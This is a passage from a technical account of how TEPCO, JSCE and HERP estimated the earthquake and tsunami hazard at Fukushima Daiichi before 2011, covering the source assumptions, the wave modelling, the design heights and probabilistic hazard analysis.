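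The two approaches differ most for stretches of fault with no known large earthquake. The segmented approach assigns such a stretch a small maximum earthquake or none, even if the last large one simply happened before written records began. Assuming that the largest known earthquake on the margin could occur anywhere along it avoids this mistake, but it sometimes means protecting a site against an earthquake that its stretch of fault cannot produce.

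According to the IAEA, international practice in the 1960s and 1970s was to increase the largest historical magnitude and assume that the earthquake occurred at the closest distance to the plant, because a short record might not contain the maximum. Japanese designers did not add this margin. It was also recommended practice to look at similar faults elsewhere, and two on the Pacific rim had recently produced earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 (Chile, 1960) and 9.2 (Alaska, 1964).

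The case against fixed segments also came from Japan. In 1975 the seismologist Masataka Ando studied the Nankai Trough, a subduction zone further south, where earthquakes had sometimes broken one segment and sometimes several together. As Synolakis and Kânoğlu summarise his paper, large earthquakes on a subduction zone vary in size, and the latest may not be the largest possible. The paper had 369 citations by the end of 2010, so Synolakis and Kânoğlu think TEPCO's scientists probably knew of it.

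The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) nevertheless divided the sea east of Japan into segments. Its 2002 method used eight zones, each with a maximum based on a historical earthquake, and none of the zones had a source at the trench off Fukushima. In its history of the method, JSCE traces the work partly to a 1998 guide in which seven ministries and agencies told planners to consider the largest earthquake they could suppose, as well as the largest tsunami on record. To allow for some uncertainty, the method required engineers to vary the position, depth and angle of each fault and keep the highest wave. TEPCO ran 145 simulations this way, but engineers could vary only the earthquakes on the method's fixed list.

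The highest wave in TEPCO's simulations came from a zone closer to shore, where TEPCO based its assumed earthquake on one from 1938. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that TEPCO designed for magnitude 7.5, whereas the IAEA, which worked from TEPCO's presentations, gives a historical magnitude of 7.9, raised to 8 in the calculations. HERP's catalogue lists the main shocks of November 1938 at 7.3 to 7.5, so the two accounts may be using different magnitude scales for the same source. Even magnitude 8 is well below what Tohoku Electric assumed at Onagawa, 120 km to the north on the same plate boundary. Its 2002 study also followed the JSCE method, but used earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6, the larger of which has eight times the moment of a magnitude 8 earthquake.

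TEPCO had been less strict about segments when it studied shaking. The IAEA reports that, for a 1993 permit application, the company reasoned that the largest known offshore earthquake could recur anywhere along the plate boundary off Fukushima, and placed one of magnitude 7.8 only 50 km from the plant. It set aside magnitude 8 earthquakes near the trench because they were too far away to shake the plant hard. That reasoning was sound for shaking, which fades quickly with distance, but not for tsunamis, which can cross an ocean.

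### What HERP concluded in July 2002

HERP also drew zones, but treated the strip beside the trench as one 800 km zone from northern Sanriku to Bōsō. Its main estimates were as follows.

| Zone | Expected size | Probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Sanriku, plate boundary | about 8.0 | 0.007 to 5% |
| Southern Sanriku, towards the trench | about 7.7 (8.0 if joined with Miyagi) | 70 to 80% |
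| Off Fukushima, landward of the trench strip | about 7.4, several in succession | 7% or less |
| Off Ibaraki | about 6.8 | about 90% |
| Trench strip, tsunami earthquake | Mt about 8.2 | about 20% anywhere; 6% on a given 200 km |
| Trench strip, break inside the Pacific plate, as in 1933 | about 8.2 | 4 to 7% anywhere; 1 to 2% on a given 200 km |

HERP calculated the 20 per cent from three tsunami earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years, those of 1611 and 1896 off Sanriku and November 1677 off Bōsō. That is an average of one every 133 years. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or 20 per cent. Each rupture is about 200 km long, a quarter of the strip, so a given stretch should break about once in 530 years. The 30-year chance for that stretch is 1 − e^(−30/530), which HERP rounded to 6 per cent.

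HERP had no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, but argued that one could happen there. The plate boundary near the trench has the same structure all along the strip, and three events were too few to show that this kind of earthquake happened only off Sanriku. The 1677 earthquake supported the argument because it happened near the southern end of the strip, and Fukushima lies between there and Sanriku. Some seismologists placed its source closer to land, which would weaken the argument. HERP considered this and decided that the evidence clearly pointed to a tsunami earthquake.

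The evaluation began by warning that data on past earthquakes were insufficient, so its probabilities and magnitudes contained errors that disaster planners should bear in mind. HERP's later revisions show how unstable such figures are. PreventionWeb's *High risk of powerful quake in northeastern Japan within 30 years* reports that, after the 2011 earthquake, HERP raised its estimate of the chance of a magnitude 7 to 7.5 earthquake off Fukushima from 10 to 50 per cent. A planner could read the original warning as a reason to add extra margin or as a reason to wait. In 2007, the Central Disaster Management Council, which prepared the government's disaster plans, decided not to include a magnitude 8 earthquake at the trench off Fukushima. According to the IAEA, the council left it out because it was unclear whether planners could assume a source where no earthquake had occurred before. Judges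 later disagreed about how much weight HERP's conclusion deserved.

The council's objection applies to any stretch of fault where no large earthquake is known, and HERP had a good counterexample. In 1994 an earthquake of magnitude 8.1 struck off eastern Hokkaido, inside the sinking plate, although nobody knew of an earlier one of that type there. But HERP was inconsistent. It knew of no large earthquake in the central Sanriku zone, landward of the trench, and inferred that a future one was fairly unlikely, though it had refused to make the same inference at the trench. It also did not consider that most of the zones might break together, as they did in 2011.

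### The theory that ruled out magnitude 9

Many seismologists had a physical reason to think that the Japan Trench could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes at subduction zones around the world. They found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moved faster than 5 cm a year. This seemed plausible because an ocean plate cools and becomes denser with age, so a young plate is buoyant and presses hard against the plate above it, and fast movement should strengthen the grip between them. The Pacific plate off north-eastern Japan is fast but about 130 million years old. For this area, the theory gave a maximum magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35.

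On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the same theory put the maximum at about magnitude 8. In 2007 Seth Stein and Emile Okal repeated the comparison with better measurements of plate speeds and new estimates of the sizes of prehistoric earthquakes, and the correlation disappeared. The following year Robert McCaffrey argued that magnitude 9 earthquakes might be possible at any subduction zone, and that the historical record was too short to rule this out.

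The apparent pattern resulted largely from that short record. Great earthquakes like the one off Sumatra recur there about every 500 years, and seismometers have existed only since the 1880s. If a zone produces a magnitude 9 earthquake once in 500 years on average, the chance that a century of recordings contains none is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. Most zones capable of magnitude 9 would therefore have looked incapable of it in 1980.

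Measurements of the plates' movement gave a second reason for doubt. If the plates converge at 8.5 cm a year, earthquakes or quiet sliding must eventually account for all of that movement. Known earthquakes off north-eastern Japan accounted for only about a fifth of it, but models based on satellite measurements from the late 1990s indicated that 54 to 65 per cent was accumulating as strain. Strain was therefore building up roughly 3.4 cm a year faster than known earthquakes released it, a gap equivalent to 34 m of slip in a thousand years. In 2006 Kanamori, the co-author of the 1980 theory, and colleagues noticed this gap off Miyagi and suggested that a very large earthquake might eventually close it. They also allowed that the fault might release the strain in slips too slow to shake the ground, or that stations on land might be unable to measure strain so far out to sea.

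Seismologists had already rejected the assumption that harmless sliding accounted for most of the plate movement on the Kuril Trench, just north of the Japan Trench. Known earthquakes accounted for about a third of that movement, but in 2003 geologists reported sand layers from tsunamis much larger than any on record there.

### Was magnitude 9 foreseeable?

*Scientific aspects of the Tohoku earthquake and Fukushima nuclear accident* (Koketsu, 2016) reviewed the assessments published before 2011. All had failed to foresee the earthquake and its tsunami, and Koketsu concluded that both the disaster and the nuclear accident were "scientifically unforeseeable at the time".

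The published estimates support much of this. Kagan and Jackson list about a dozen for the area, most between magnitude 7 and 8.5. Both foreign and Japanese seismologists made these estimates, so the error was not unique to TEPCO or its advisers. The theory had also been discredited only recently. McCaffrey's paper appeared about three years before the earthquake, and new results in seismology take a long time to change how planners prepare.

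Kagan and Jackson nevertheless argue that seismologists should have seen the danger. They fitted a standard curve for the frequency of earthquakes of different sizes to the record from Japan to Kamchatka between 1977 and 2010. Their best estimate of the magnitude at which the frequency of the largest earthquakes begins to tail off was 8.7, but only the lower limit, about 8.2, was reliable, and the data gave no upper limit. They then calculated how large the biggest earthquakes must be to account for the movement of the plates, and got 9.0 to 9.7 for every major subduction zone.

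This second result is sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the assumed width of the locked zone changes it by about 0.6, and versions published in 1997 and 2004 gave roughly 8.6 and 9.6. Kagan and Jackson also made their argument about north-eastern Japan after the earthquake, when its magnitude was known. Their estimate that magnitude 9 earthquakes recur there about every 350 years is hard to reconcile with the longer intervals between sand layers on the Sendai plain. The statistical result is more persuasive, because it needs only a catalogue that anyone could have used in 2010, and its lower limit was already above the magnitudes of 7 to 8 on the official hazard map.

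Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, blamed the low official figures on the characteristic earthquake theory, in particular the belief that a fault segment's length or history limits the size of its earthquakes. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that the best practice for a nuclear plant, where planners consider thousands of years, was to assume that the largest earthquake inferred for the coast could happen anywhere along it. This would have meant a design earthquake of at least magnitude 8.2, and would not have required anyone to predict magnitude 9.

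They add that the IAEA advised analysts from 2002 to consider earthquake sources within 150 km of a plant, and from 2010 to consider those within 300 km. This point is weaker than it looks, because the coordinates in their table place the centres of the 869 and 1611 earthquakes about 270 km from Fukushima Daiichi, which was outside the recommended range until a year before the accident. The argument for moving the largest earthquake along the coast does not depend on that radius.

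The disagreement is partly about what "foreseeable" means. Koketsu is right that nobody had good grounds before 2011 to forecast a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan. But a bounding envelope requires the designer to have grounds for excluding anything larger. By 2008 the main theoretical reason for excluding magnitude 9 had failed, and the historical record was too short to provide another. After the 2011 earthquake, Okal told EarthSky that seismologists should treat any sufficiently long fault zone, including quiet ones such as Tonga and the Antilles, as capable of very large earthquakes.

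### A wave above 10 m did not require magnitude 9

Water would flood the reactor buildings at Units 1 to 4 if it rose above the ground there, which was at 10 m. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers took a source model of the 1896 earthquake, of magnitude 8.3, and moved it down the trench to Fukushima, as HERP's conclusion implied they should. The calculated water level reached 15.7 m at one end of the site. They also tried a source model of the 869 earthquake, of magnitude 8.4, and the calculated level stayed below 10 m. The two models had almost the same magnitude, but only the first predicted flooding of the reactor buildings, so the position and shape of the fault mattered as much as the magnitude.

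Koketsu calls the accident unforeseeable, but also points out that a 2008 assessment for a neighbouring zone had yielded tsunami heights above the plant, and concludes that nuclear operators should prepare for such results. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who disagree that the accident was unforeseeable, reach the same conclusion.

TEPCO would have had to doubt HERP's assessment of the trench off Fukushima very strongly to consider the danger negligible. HERP's rate for a given 200 km stretch was once in 530 years. Suppose an engineer gave HERP only a one in ten chance of being right, and assumed that otherwise no such earthquake could happen there. The expected rate would still be once in 5,300 years, nearly twice the once-in-10,000-years level that Acton and Hibbs describe as international practice. To get below that level, the engineer would have needed to be about 95 per cent sure that HERP was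 wrong.

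## Calculating the height of the wave at the plant

Once engineers have chosen an earthquake, they work out how high it would raise the sea at the plant. Before 2002, the national safety guideline told Japanese power companies to consider tsunamis in their designs, but each company settled the details for its own sites. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) gave them a common procedure. The committee that wrote it included Kenji Satake, who later led the work on source models for the Jōgan tsunami.

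As in the simulations of the Jōgan tsunami, engineers start with a fault and calculate the movement of the seabed and the resulting wave. They repeat the calculation with different details for the fault, keep the highest result and add the tide.

### From the fault to the seabed

The method treats the fault as a flat rectangle that slips by the same amount everywhere. Nine numbers describe the fault. Three give the position and depth of its upper edge, and three give its length *L*, width *W* and slip *D*. The last three are angles that give its compass direction, its dip (how steeply it slopes) and the direction in which it slips.

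The assumed magnitude fixes the seismic moment, which is the product of the fault's length, width and slip and the rigidity of the rock. For the zone off Fukushima, JSCE listed a fault based on the 1938 earthquake, 100 km long and 60 km wide, with 2.3 m of slip. With a rigidity of 50 gigapascals, the moment is 6.9 × 10²⁰ newton metres, which corresponds to magnitude 7.8. To model an earthquake 0.1 larger in magnitude, an engineer multiplies the length, width and slip by 1.12 each, which multiplies the moment by 1.41.

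A standard formula from the theory of elasticity then gives the rise or fall of the seabed at every point above the fault. Engineers assume that the sea surface takes the same shape at the same instant. In reality, a large rupture can last up to two minutes, but JSCE judged that the delay does not significantly affect the result.

### From the open sea to the shore

A tsunami is tens or hundreds of kilometres long in the open ocean, which is only a few kilometres deep. The water therefore moves almost horizontally, at nearly the same speed from surface to bottom, and engineers need to calculate only one speed for each point on the map. They use the shallow-water equations, which for a wave travelling in one direction are:

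∂*η*/∂*t* + ∂(*Hu*)/∂*x* = 0

∂*u*/∂*t* + *u* ∂*u*/∂*x* + *g* ∂*η*/∂*x* + *F* = 0

Here *η* is the height of the surface above its still level, *H* the total depth of the water, *u* its speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *F* the friction with the seabed. The symbol ∂ marks a rate of change over time *t* or distance *x*. According to the first equation, the surface rises wherever more water flows in than out. According to the second, water speeds up as it runs down a slope in the surface, and friction slows it. The term *u* ∂*u*/∂*x* accounts for the momentum that moving water carries, which steepens the front of the wave near the coast. JSCE told engineers to include this term wherever the sea is less than 200 m deep.

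In deep water the equations give a wave speed of √(*gh*), where *h* is the depth, or about 200 m/s in 4,000 m of water and 10 m/s in 10 m. The front of the wave slows first, so the water behind catches up, and the wave's length decreases as its height increases. If the wave loses little energy, its height grows by the fourth root of the ratio of the depths. Between depths of 150 m and 10 m, that is a factor of 15^(1/4), or 1.97. TEPCO's *Report on investigation results regarding tsunami generated by the Tohoku-Taiheiyou-Oki-Earthquake* gives simulated factors of 2.0 and 2.1 between the same depths off its two Fukushima plants.

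Nobody can solve the equations by hand for a real coastline, so a computer divides the sea into squares and calculates the water level and flow in each, in short time steps. The squares can be large in the open ocean but must be small near the coast, where the seabed and harbour walls redirect the water. Engineers therefore nest finer grids inside coarser ones. JSCE recommended at least 20 squares per wavelength at the source, and squares of about 25 m at a simple shoreline. Synolakis and Kânoğlu describe TEPCO's model as having seven grids, with squares from 4,320 m down to 20 m.

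Halving the width of the grid squares requires eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many squares and twice as many time steps. The steps have to be shorter because the calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross too much of a square in one step.

The simplest way to model the shoreline is as an infinitely high wall that reflects the whole wave. The alternative is to let the water run up over the land, with the computer checking at every time step which grid squares are wet.

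Before using the model on future earthquakes, engineers test it on past ones. They divide the recorded height at each place by the calculated height and take the geometric mean of the ratios, *K*, and their geometric standard deviation, *κ*. JSCE accepted a model if *K* was between 0.95 and 1.05 and *κ* was below 1.45. A model can therefore pass with large errors at individual places. If *κ* is at the limit of 1.45 and the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, about one recorded height in six is more than 45 per cent above the calculated one.

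### Searching for the worst case

In what the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) called a parametric study, engineers rerun the tsunami simulation with different positions, depths and angles for the fault. They keep each value within a "reasonable range", such as one standard deviation of the values from past earthquakes. To save computing time, they vary the most important factors first, then take the worst fault found so far and vary the minor ones. This can miss a worse combination that a full search would find.

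Engineers keep the run that raises the water highest at the plant and add the average high tide. They also keep the run that lowers it furthest, because a plant cannot draw cooling water if its intake is dry. The calculated high-water level has to exceed that of every known tsunami at the site, and the highest waves from the whole set of runs have to exceed the records from the nearby coast. JSCE found that design heights obtained this way were on average twice the historical heights.

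### The figures for Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* lists the design water levels in order. It includes the 2008 trial calculations but not their results, which Synolakis and Kânoğlu, among others, have since reported.

| Date | Assumed source | Height above O.P. |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as measured at Onahama | 3.1 m |
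| 1994 | Older tsunamis found in the literature | 3.5 m |
| 2002 | Earthquake off Fukushima, based on 1938 (JSCE method) | 5.4 to 5.7 m |
| 2008, trial | HERP's conclusion: 1896 earthquake moved to the trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 m at the seafront, 15.7 m at the south of the site |
| 2008, trial | Jōgan earthquake, source model by Satake and colleagues | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
| 2009 | As in 2002, with newer data on the seabed and tides | 5.4 to 6.1 m |
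| November 2010 | Nearby earthquake, or one of magnitude 9.5 off Chile | 5.7 m (4.4 m of wave and 1.3 m of tide) |
| 11 March 2011 | Measured after the tsunami | 14 to 15 m |

Better data on the seabed and tides raised the highest calculated wave height by only 0.4 m in the 2009 revision, whereas changing the assumed tsunami source in 2008 had raised it by at least 3 m.

The last calculated figure in the table, 5.7 m, is odd because TEPCO presented it at an international symposium more than a year after obtaining 6.1 m. Synolakis and Kânoğlu treat the presentation as a new study, prompted by the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, and as the company's last chance to find its mistake. They may be right, but TEPCO may instead have been presenting its 2002 result, which was also 5.7 m. It told the symposium that it had confirmed the safety of its plants with the 2002 method.

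### Why one calculation gave both 10.2 m and 15.7 m

Risk Frontiers' *Ten Years After the 2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* gives two results from the 2008 trial calculation, both for the same simulated tsunami. The highest wave was 10.2 m, and the highest run-up, at the southern end of the site, was 15.7 m. Accounts of the calculation often quote only one of these figures, which makes the accounts seem to disagree.

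Once a tsunami reaches land, its height varies from place to place. Moving water piles up when it hits a slope or a building, and the shape of the ground can concentrate the flow in one part of a site. Water that arrives at speed *u* and stops completely can rise by *u*²/2*g*, which is about 5 m for a flow of 10 m/s. A rise of this size is realistic, since Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite estimated speeds of 10 to 18 m/s over land on Okushiri in 1993.

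The 2011 tsunami varied in the same way. It damaged the plant's tide gauge, but TEPCO later estimated by simulation that the water there rose about 13.1 m above its normal level. Around Units 1 to 4, surveyors found marks 11.5 m to 15.5 m above O.P., and 16 to 17 m in a few places. The gap between the two heights is usually smaller for a smaller wave. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant on the Sea of Japan, TEPCO now assumes a tsunami of 6.8 m at the water intake and 7.6 m at its highest run-up.

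The difference was critical at Fukushima Daiichi because the ground at Units 1 to 4 was at 10 m. A reader who saw only the 10.2 m figure might expect 20 cm of water at the doors, but the 15.7 m estimate meant more than 5 m of water at the southern end. TEPCO's managers had both figures and asked for more research before changing the design.

### How much margin the method contained

TEPCO maintained after the accident that its earlier analysis had been conservative. The parametric study did include a margin. Engineers moved and tilted the fault of the 1938 earthquake in their model to find the highest wave it could produce at the plant, and the result, 5.7 m, was 1.8 times the Chilean reading. But the margin was relative to recorded tsunamis, and if the record is missing the large ones, even twice the highest recorded level may be too low.

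Synolakis and Kânoğlu object that TEPCO applied no safety factor to the result. Standards for nuclear plants call for a factor of 1.5 on the shaking from the design earthquake, although they did not know whether Japan applied it. Tsunami heights are more uncertain than shaking, so they argue that the factor should have been at least as large. JSCE's committee had recognised that even a model that is right on average has a 50 per cent chance of giving too low a height at any one place, and that multiplying the results by a factor would reduce this chance. It decided against doing so because nobody had established how large the factor should be. That is a weak reason, because leaving the results unchanged is equivalent to using a factor of 1, which is the least cautious choice.

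Even if the engineers had multiplied their estimates by 1.5, they would still have expected the basements of the reactor buildings to stay dry. The 5.7 m estimate would have become 8.6 m and the 6.1 m estimate 9.2 m, both below the ground at the buildings. They would, however, have had to plan for losing the pumps on the shore. Doubling the 5.7 m estimate gives 11.4 m, enough to flood the site, and matching the actual water level would have taken a factor of about 2.5.

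Their other criticisms concern the calculation presented in 2010. A 20 m grid divides the plant's small harbour into only about 27 by 34 squares, which is too coarse to show the details of the breakwater. US government modellers routinely used 10 m, and a 2010 study of a Greek harbour of similar size used 2 m. TEPCO's grid did satisfy the rule of thumb of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), and there is good evidence that errors from the grid were not decisive. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) gives *κ* values for simulations of the 2011 tsunami that start from a realistic source. These were 1.3 to 1.4 over a wide area, and 1.22 to 1.35 in a study with 5.5 m squares around the sites. Errors of 20 to 40 per cent matter, but they are too small to explain the difference between 14 m and 6 m.

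The presentation also appears to have contained no calculation of water flowing over the site. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare this to treating a tsunami as a bath filling up, with the same level at the shore and inland. Their earlier experiments had shown that a long wave can rise to more than twice its height against a vertical wall. TEPCO could evidently calculate levels inland, since it had done so in a 2008 trial, where the run-up was 1.54 times the height at the seafront. Applying that ratio to 5.7 m gives 8.8 m, again below 10 m. This is only a rough check, because the ratio would be different for a smaller wave, but it suggests that a flooding calculation would have shown a threat to the shore pumps rather than the reactor buildings.

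TEPCO considered only one source of distant earthquakes, off Chile. JSCE had assumed that the largest possible tsunamis from Chile and from the Cascadia fault off North America had already happened, and that changing the details of such a distant fault would hardly affect the wave height in Japan. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compared ruptures of equal size around the Pacific and found that some would send waves up to three times as high towards Fukushima as a rupture at the site of the 2010 Chilean earthquake. TEPCO should have tried several sources, although this omission had nothing to do with the 2011 tsunami, which started off Japan.

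A simpler check, comparing the estimate with recent tsunamis worldwide, would have raised more doubt than any of these refinements. Between 1992 and 2010, earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 to 8.8 caused 20 tsunamis whose highest points on land ranged from 3 to 30 m. The 4.4 m estimated for Fukushima Daiichi was near the bottom of that range. Those heights come from the worst spot on each coast, so they do not prove that the estimate was wrong, but a reviewer who knew them would have asked why it was so low. Some of the most extreme cases involved landslides on the seabed. In 1998 an earthquake of about magnitude 7 off Papua New Guinea triggered one, and the water was more than 12 m deep on land. JSCE had left landslides out, arguing that the recorded heights engineers used to test their models already included the effects of any past ones.

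### Why varying the parameters could not correct the source

Suppose that *h*(*s*, *p*) is the height of the wave at the plant from an earthquake source *s* with position, depth and angles *p*. A parametric study of one source, *s*₀, finds the largest value of *h*(*s*₀, *p*). A bounding envelope requires the largest value of *h* for every source that could occur, which is never smaller than the value for *s*₀ and may be far larger. Running more simulations of *s*₀ only improves the estimate of the greatest wave height that *s*₀ can produce at the plant.

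The faults in JSCE's list show how large the difference was. A fault with slip *D* and dip *δ* has a vertical slip of roughly *D* sin *δ*, which gives a rough idea of how far the seabed rises. For the fault off Fukushima, with 2.3 m of slip and a dip of 10 degrees, the vertical slip is 0.4 m. Doubling the dip to 20 degrees, a large change, raises it to 0.8 m. For the 1896 fault, with 9.7 m of slip at 20 degrees, it is 3.3 m. No change of dip can give the first fault as much vertical slip as the second, because its total slip is too small. JSCE acknowledged that the uncertainty in magnitude was "not directly considered", and hoped that varying the other parameters would cover it.

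The Onagawa study also points to the assumed earthquake, since the same method gave 13.6 m there when larger earthquakes were assumed. In slides made after the accident, TEPCO called the assumed size of the fault the most important factor in estimating tsunami height. For Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, it has since raised the largest earthquake it assumes in the eastern Sea of Japan from about magnitude 7.85 to 8.6. Synolakis and Kânoğlu criticise the grid, but they also warn against too much attention to such refinements. They criticise regulators and consultants who have asked for more elaborate wave equations since 2011 while neglecting the much larger uncertainty in the assumed earthquake.

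How far the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) was to blame for TEPCO's choice is debatable. In a statement defending the 2002 method, JSCE pointed out that the method alone does not determine the wave height at any site, because users have to choose the source and the seabed data from the latest knowledge. That is true, and the text did allow a magnitude "equal to or greater than" the largest on record. But it also stated that the largest earthquake in each zone along the plate boundary would already have occurred, and it supplied a table of maximum magnitudes. A company that copied its figure from the table was following the method as written and had little reason to pay for protection against a larger earthquake.

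### What the 2016 revision changed

In 2016 JSCE conceded that it had used the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark and had expected users to add new knowledge as it became available. The new edition removed several of the limits on the tsunami source.

| | 2002 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest earthquake | Based on the largest recorded in each zone | Also draws on great earthquakes worldwide; several zones may break together |
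| Slip on the fault | The same everywhere | Uneven, where there is evidence for it |
| What engineers vary | Mainly position, depth and angles | Also length, width, amount of slip, and where the break starts and how fast it spreads |
| Causes | Earthquakes | Also landslides and volcanoes; a landslide may coincide with an earthquake |
| Effects on the plant | Water level | Also the force of the water, floating debris and moving sand |

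Uneven slip matters because waves from different parts of a fault can arrive together. In its reconstruction of the 2011 tsunami, TEPCO traced almost all of the difference in wave height between its two Fukushima plants to six blocks of the fault with large slip. The crests from most of these blocks reached Fukushima Daiichi at about the same time and added up to 13 m. At Fukushima Daini, they were more spread out in time and added up to only 9 m. A rectangular fault model with the same slip everywhere cannot reproduce this pattern.

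In the revision, JSCE also tells engineers to allow for movement of the site. The ground at the two Fukushima plants sank by 0.5 to 0.65 m in the earthquake, which had the same effect as raising the sea by that amount. Engineers still check their estimates against past tsunamis, but JSCE now describes exceeding them as a minimum requirement.

Engineers still choose which tsunami sources to include, and how far to vary them, by what seems reasonable. JSCE states that its approach does not imply a universal maximum for any type of tsunami. For this reason it added a second kind of analysis, which estimates how often each height will occur, and the number of cases has grown as a result. *Modeling of Tsunami Scenarios for Refinement of Fragility Assessment* (Nishi, Kihara and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of possible tsunami sources for one plant at hundreds to thousands, too many for engineers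 to simulate how each would flood the site.

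## Estimating how often a given height will be exceeded

TEPCO's tsunami estimate of 5.7 m did not include a frequency, so neither the company nor its regulator could tell from it whether a higher tsunami would come once in 500 years or once in a million years. Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis estimates that frequency. *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, by Annaka, Satake and colleagues, pointed out in 2006 that engineers commonly used this kind of analysis for earthquake shaking but rarely for tsunamis. One co-author worked for TEPCO, whose engineers tried the method on Fukushima the same year.

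### From a list of earthquakes to a curve

The analyst lists the earthquakes that could raise the water at the site, each with a yearly rate and a simulated wave height. Because simulations have errors, the analyst treats the computed height as the middle of a spread of possible heights. The exceedance frequency of a height *h* is then

λ(*h*) = Σ *ν*ᵢ × P(*H* > *h* | *i*)

Here *ν*ᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquake *i*, and P(*H* > *h* | *i*) is the chance that its tsunami rises above *h*. Σ is the sum over all the earthquakes on the list. Repeating the sum for many heights and plotting the results gives a hazard curve.

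If a fault has broken several times, analysts can estimate the earthquake rate from the average interval and the date of the last break. Very large earthquakes usually have no such history, so analysts often extend the Gutenberg–Richter law to them: log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*, where *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more. The constant *b* is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

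JSCE's method models the spread of heights as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The curve's width, *β*, is the natural logarithm of *κ*, the measure of scatter that engineers get by testing a simulation against past tsunamis. In slides for a course on JSCE's 2016 method, Kurita (栗田) gives the simplest case, a single earthquake that happens once in 100 years and has a computed height of 10 m, with a *β* of 0.223. The table shows three points on that curve, then repeats them with a *β* of 0.438, the largest value in JSCE's guidance.

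| Height | *β* = 0.223 (*κ* = 1.25) | *β* = 0.438 (*κ* = 1.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | once in 200 years | once in 200 years |
| 15 m | once in 2,900 years | once in 560 years |
| 20 m | once in 106,000 years | once in 1,800 years |

Both columns use the same earthquake and the same computed tsunami. They differ only in the assumed error of the simulation, which changes the estimated frequency of exceeding 20 m by a factor of 60. At the rare end of a hazard curve, the estimated frequency depends heavily on how large the analyst thinks the model's error might be.

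### Rival models on a logic tree

The sum above accounts for chance, such as which year will bring the next earthquake, but not for epistemic uncertainty, such as whether a large earthquake can happen at the trench off Fukushima at all. Analysts represent epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree. Each fork is an open question, each branch is a possible answer, and experts give the branches at each fork weights that add up to 1. Every path through the tree produces its own hazard curve, weighted by the product of the branch weights along the path. Four questions with three answers each would give 81 curves. The analyst can then report their weighted mean, their median, or both.

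The choice between mean and median can decide whether a plant looks safe. Take an invented site with two rival models. Model A, with a weight of 0.8, gives a 10 m wave a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. Model B, with a weight of 0.2, gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean is

0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.000208

or about 2.1 in 10,000 a year. Model B supplies 96 per cent of it. The median is simply model A's figure, 1 in 100,000, because more than half of the weight lies there. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant fails on the mean by a factor of two and passes on the median by a factor of ten. For the mean to pass, the experts would have to give model A a weight of at least 0.91.

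Percentile curves for this site would show the experts' disagreement as a hundredfold jump between the 50th and 84th percentiles. The 5th, 16th and 50th percentiles follow model A, and the 84th and 95th follow model B. Neither model predicts the mean of 2.1 in 10,000. The true frequency is far lower than that if model A is right and almost five times higher if model B is. The mean is the rate to use when someone has to decide before knowing which model is correct.

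### What expert weights can represent

Weights let a model that most experts reject count in proportion to the chance that it is right. They also put the judgement in writing, so others can dispute it. Leaving an earthquake out of a deterministic study amounts to giving it a weight of zero, usually without anyone having to defend that choice.

A model's weight can easily be mistaken for the share of experts who prefer it. If two experts in ten prefer model B, its chance of being right is not necessarily 20 per cent, because the other eight may all rely on the same mistaken theory. Before the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, many seismologists had the same physical reason for ruling out magnitude 9 at the Japan Trench. Polling more of them would have made the low weight on such an earthquake look better supported without adding any evidence.

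Equal weights are ambiguous too, because a split of 0.5 and 0.5 may mean good evidence on both sides or hardly any on either. This worried a critic who wrote to the chairman of HERP's earthquake committee in August 2002, eight days after the forecast for the Japan Trench appeared. According to a court judgment published by MEXT (2026), Japan's education and science ministry, the critic called it dangerous to use such uncertain results directly in the national maps of expected shaking, and asked HERP to leave the unknown as unknown. The critic added that the committee's findings had far more influence on society than a single research paper. The chairman replied that HERP knew of the problem and would study how to handle it.

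The objection is fair for maps, since a map with one colour per district cannot show uncertainty, but it is less persuasive for a plant. An engineer has to choose a height for the wall, and leaving an earthquake out of the calculation gives the same height as assuming it cannot happen.

A more serious limitation is that the weights add up to 1 over the models on the tree, so any model left off the tree gets a weight of zero. At the invented site, a missing branch with a weight of only 0.05 and a rate of once in 500 years would by itself contribute 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the regulator's entire limit.

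### Why data cannot settle the rare end of the curve

Confirming a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year from a site's own record would take about 30,000 years without an exceedance, so no operator can check such a figure by observation. A pair of calculations in Epstein (2011), *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, shows how data can inform estimates of more moderate frequencies. Epstein, a risk analyst working in Tokyo, estimated the rate of tsunamis of 8 m or more on the Sendai plain with Bayes' theorem, which combines a starting belief about the rate with the evidence. Epstein started by treating all rates up to once in 100 years as equally likely. The last column below repeats the calculation with another reasonable starting belief, that each tenfold range of rates is equally likely.

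| Evidence | Mean rate, Epstein's start | Mean rate, alternative start |
|---|---|---|
| Three large tsunamis in 2,800 years | once in 700 years | once in 930 years |
| None in 399 years | once in 430 years | once in 2,000 years |

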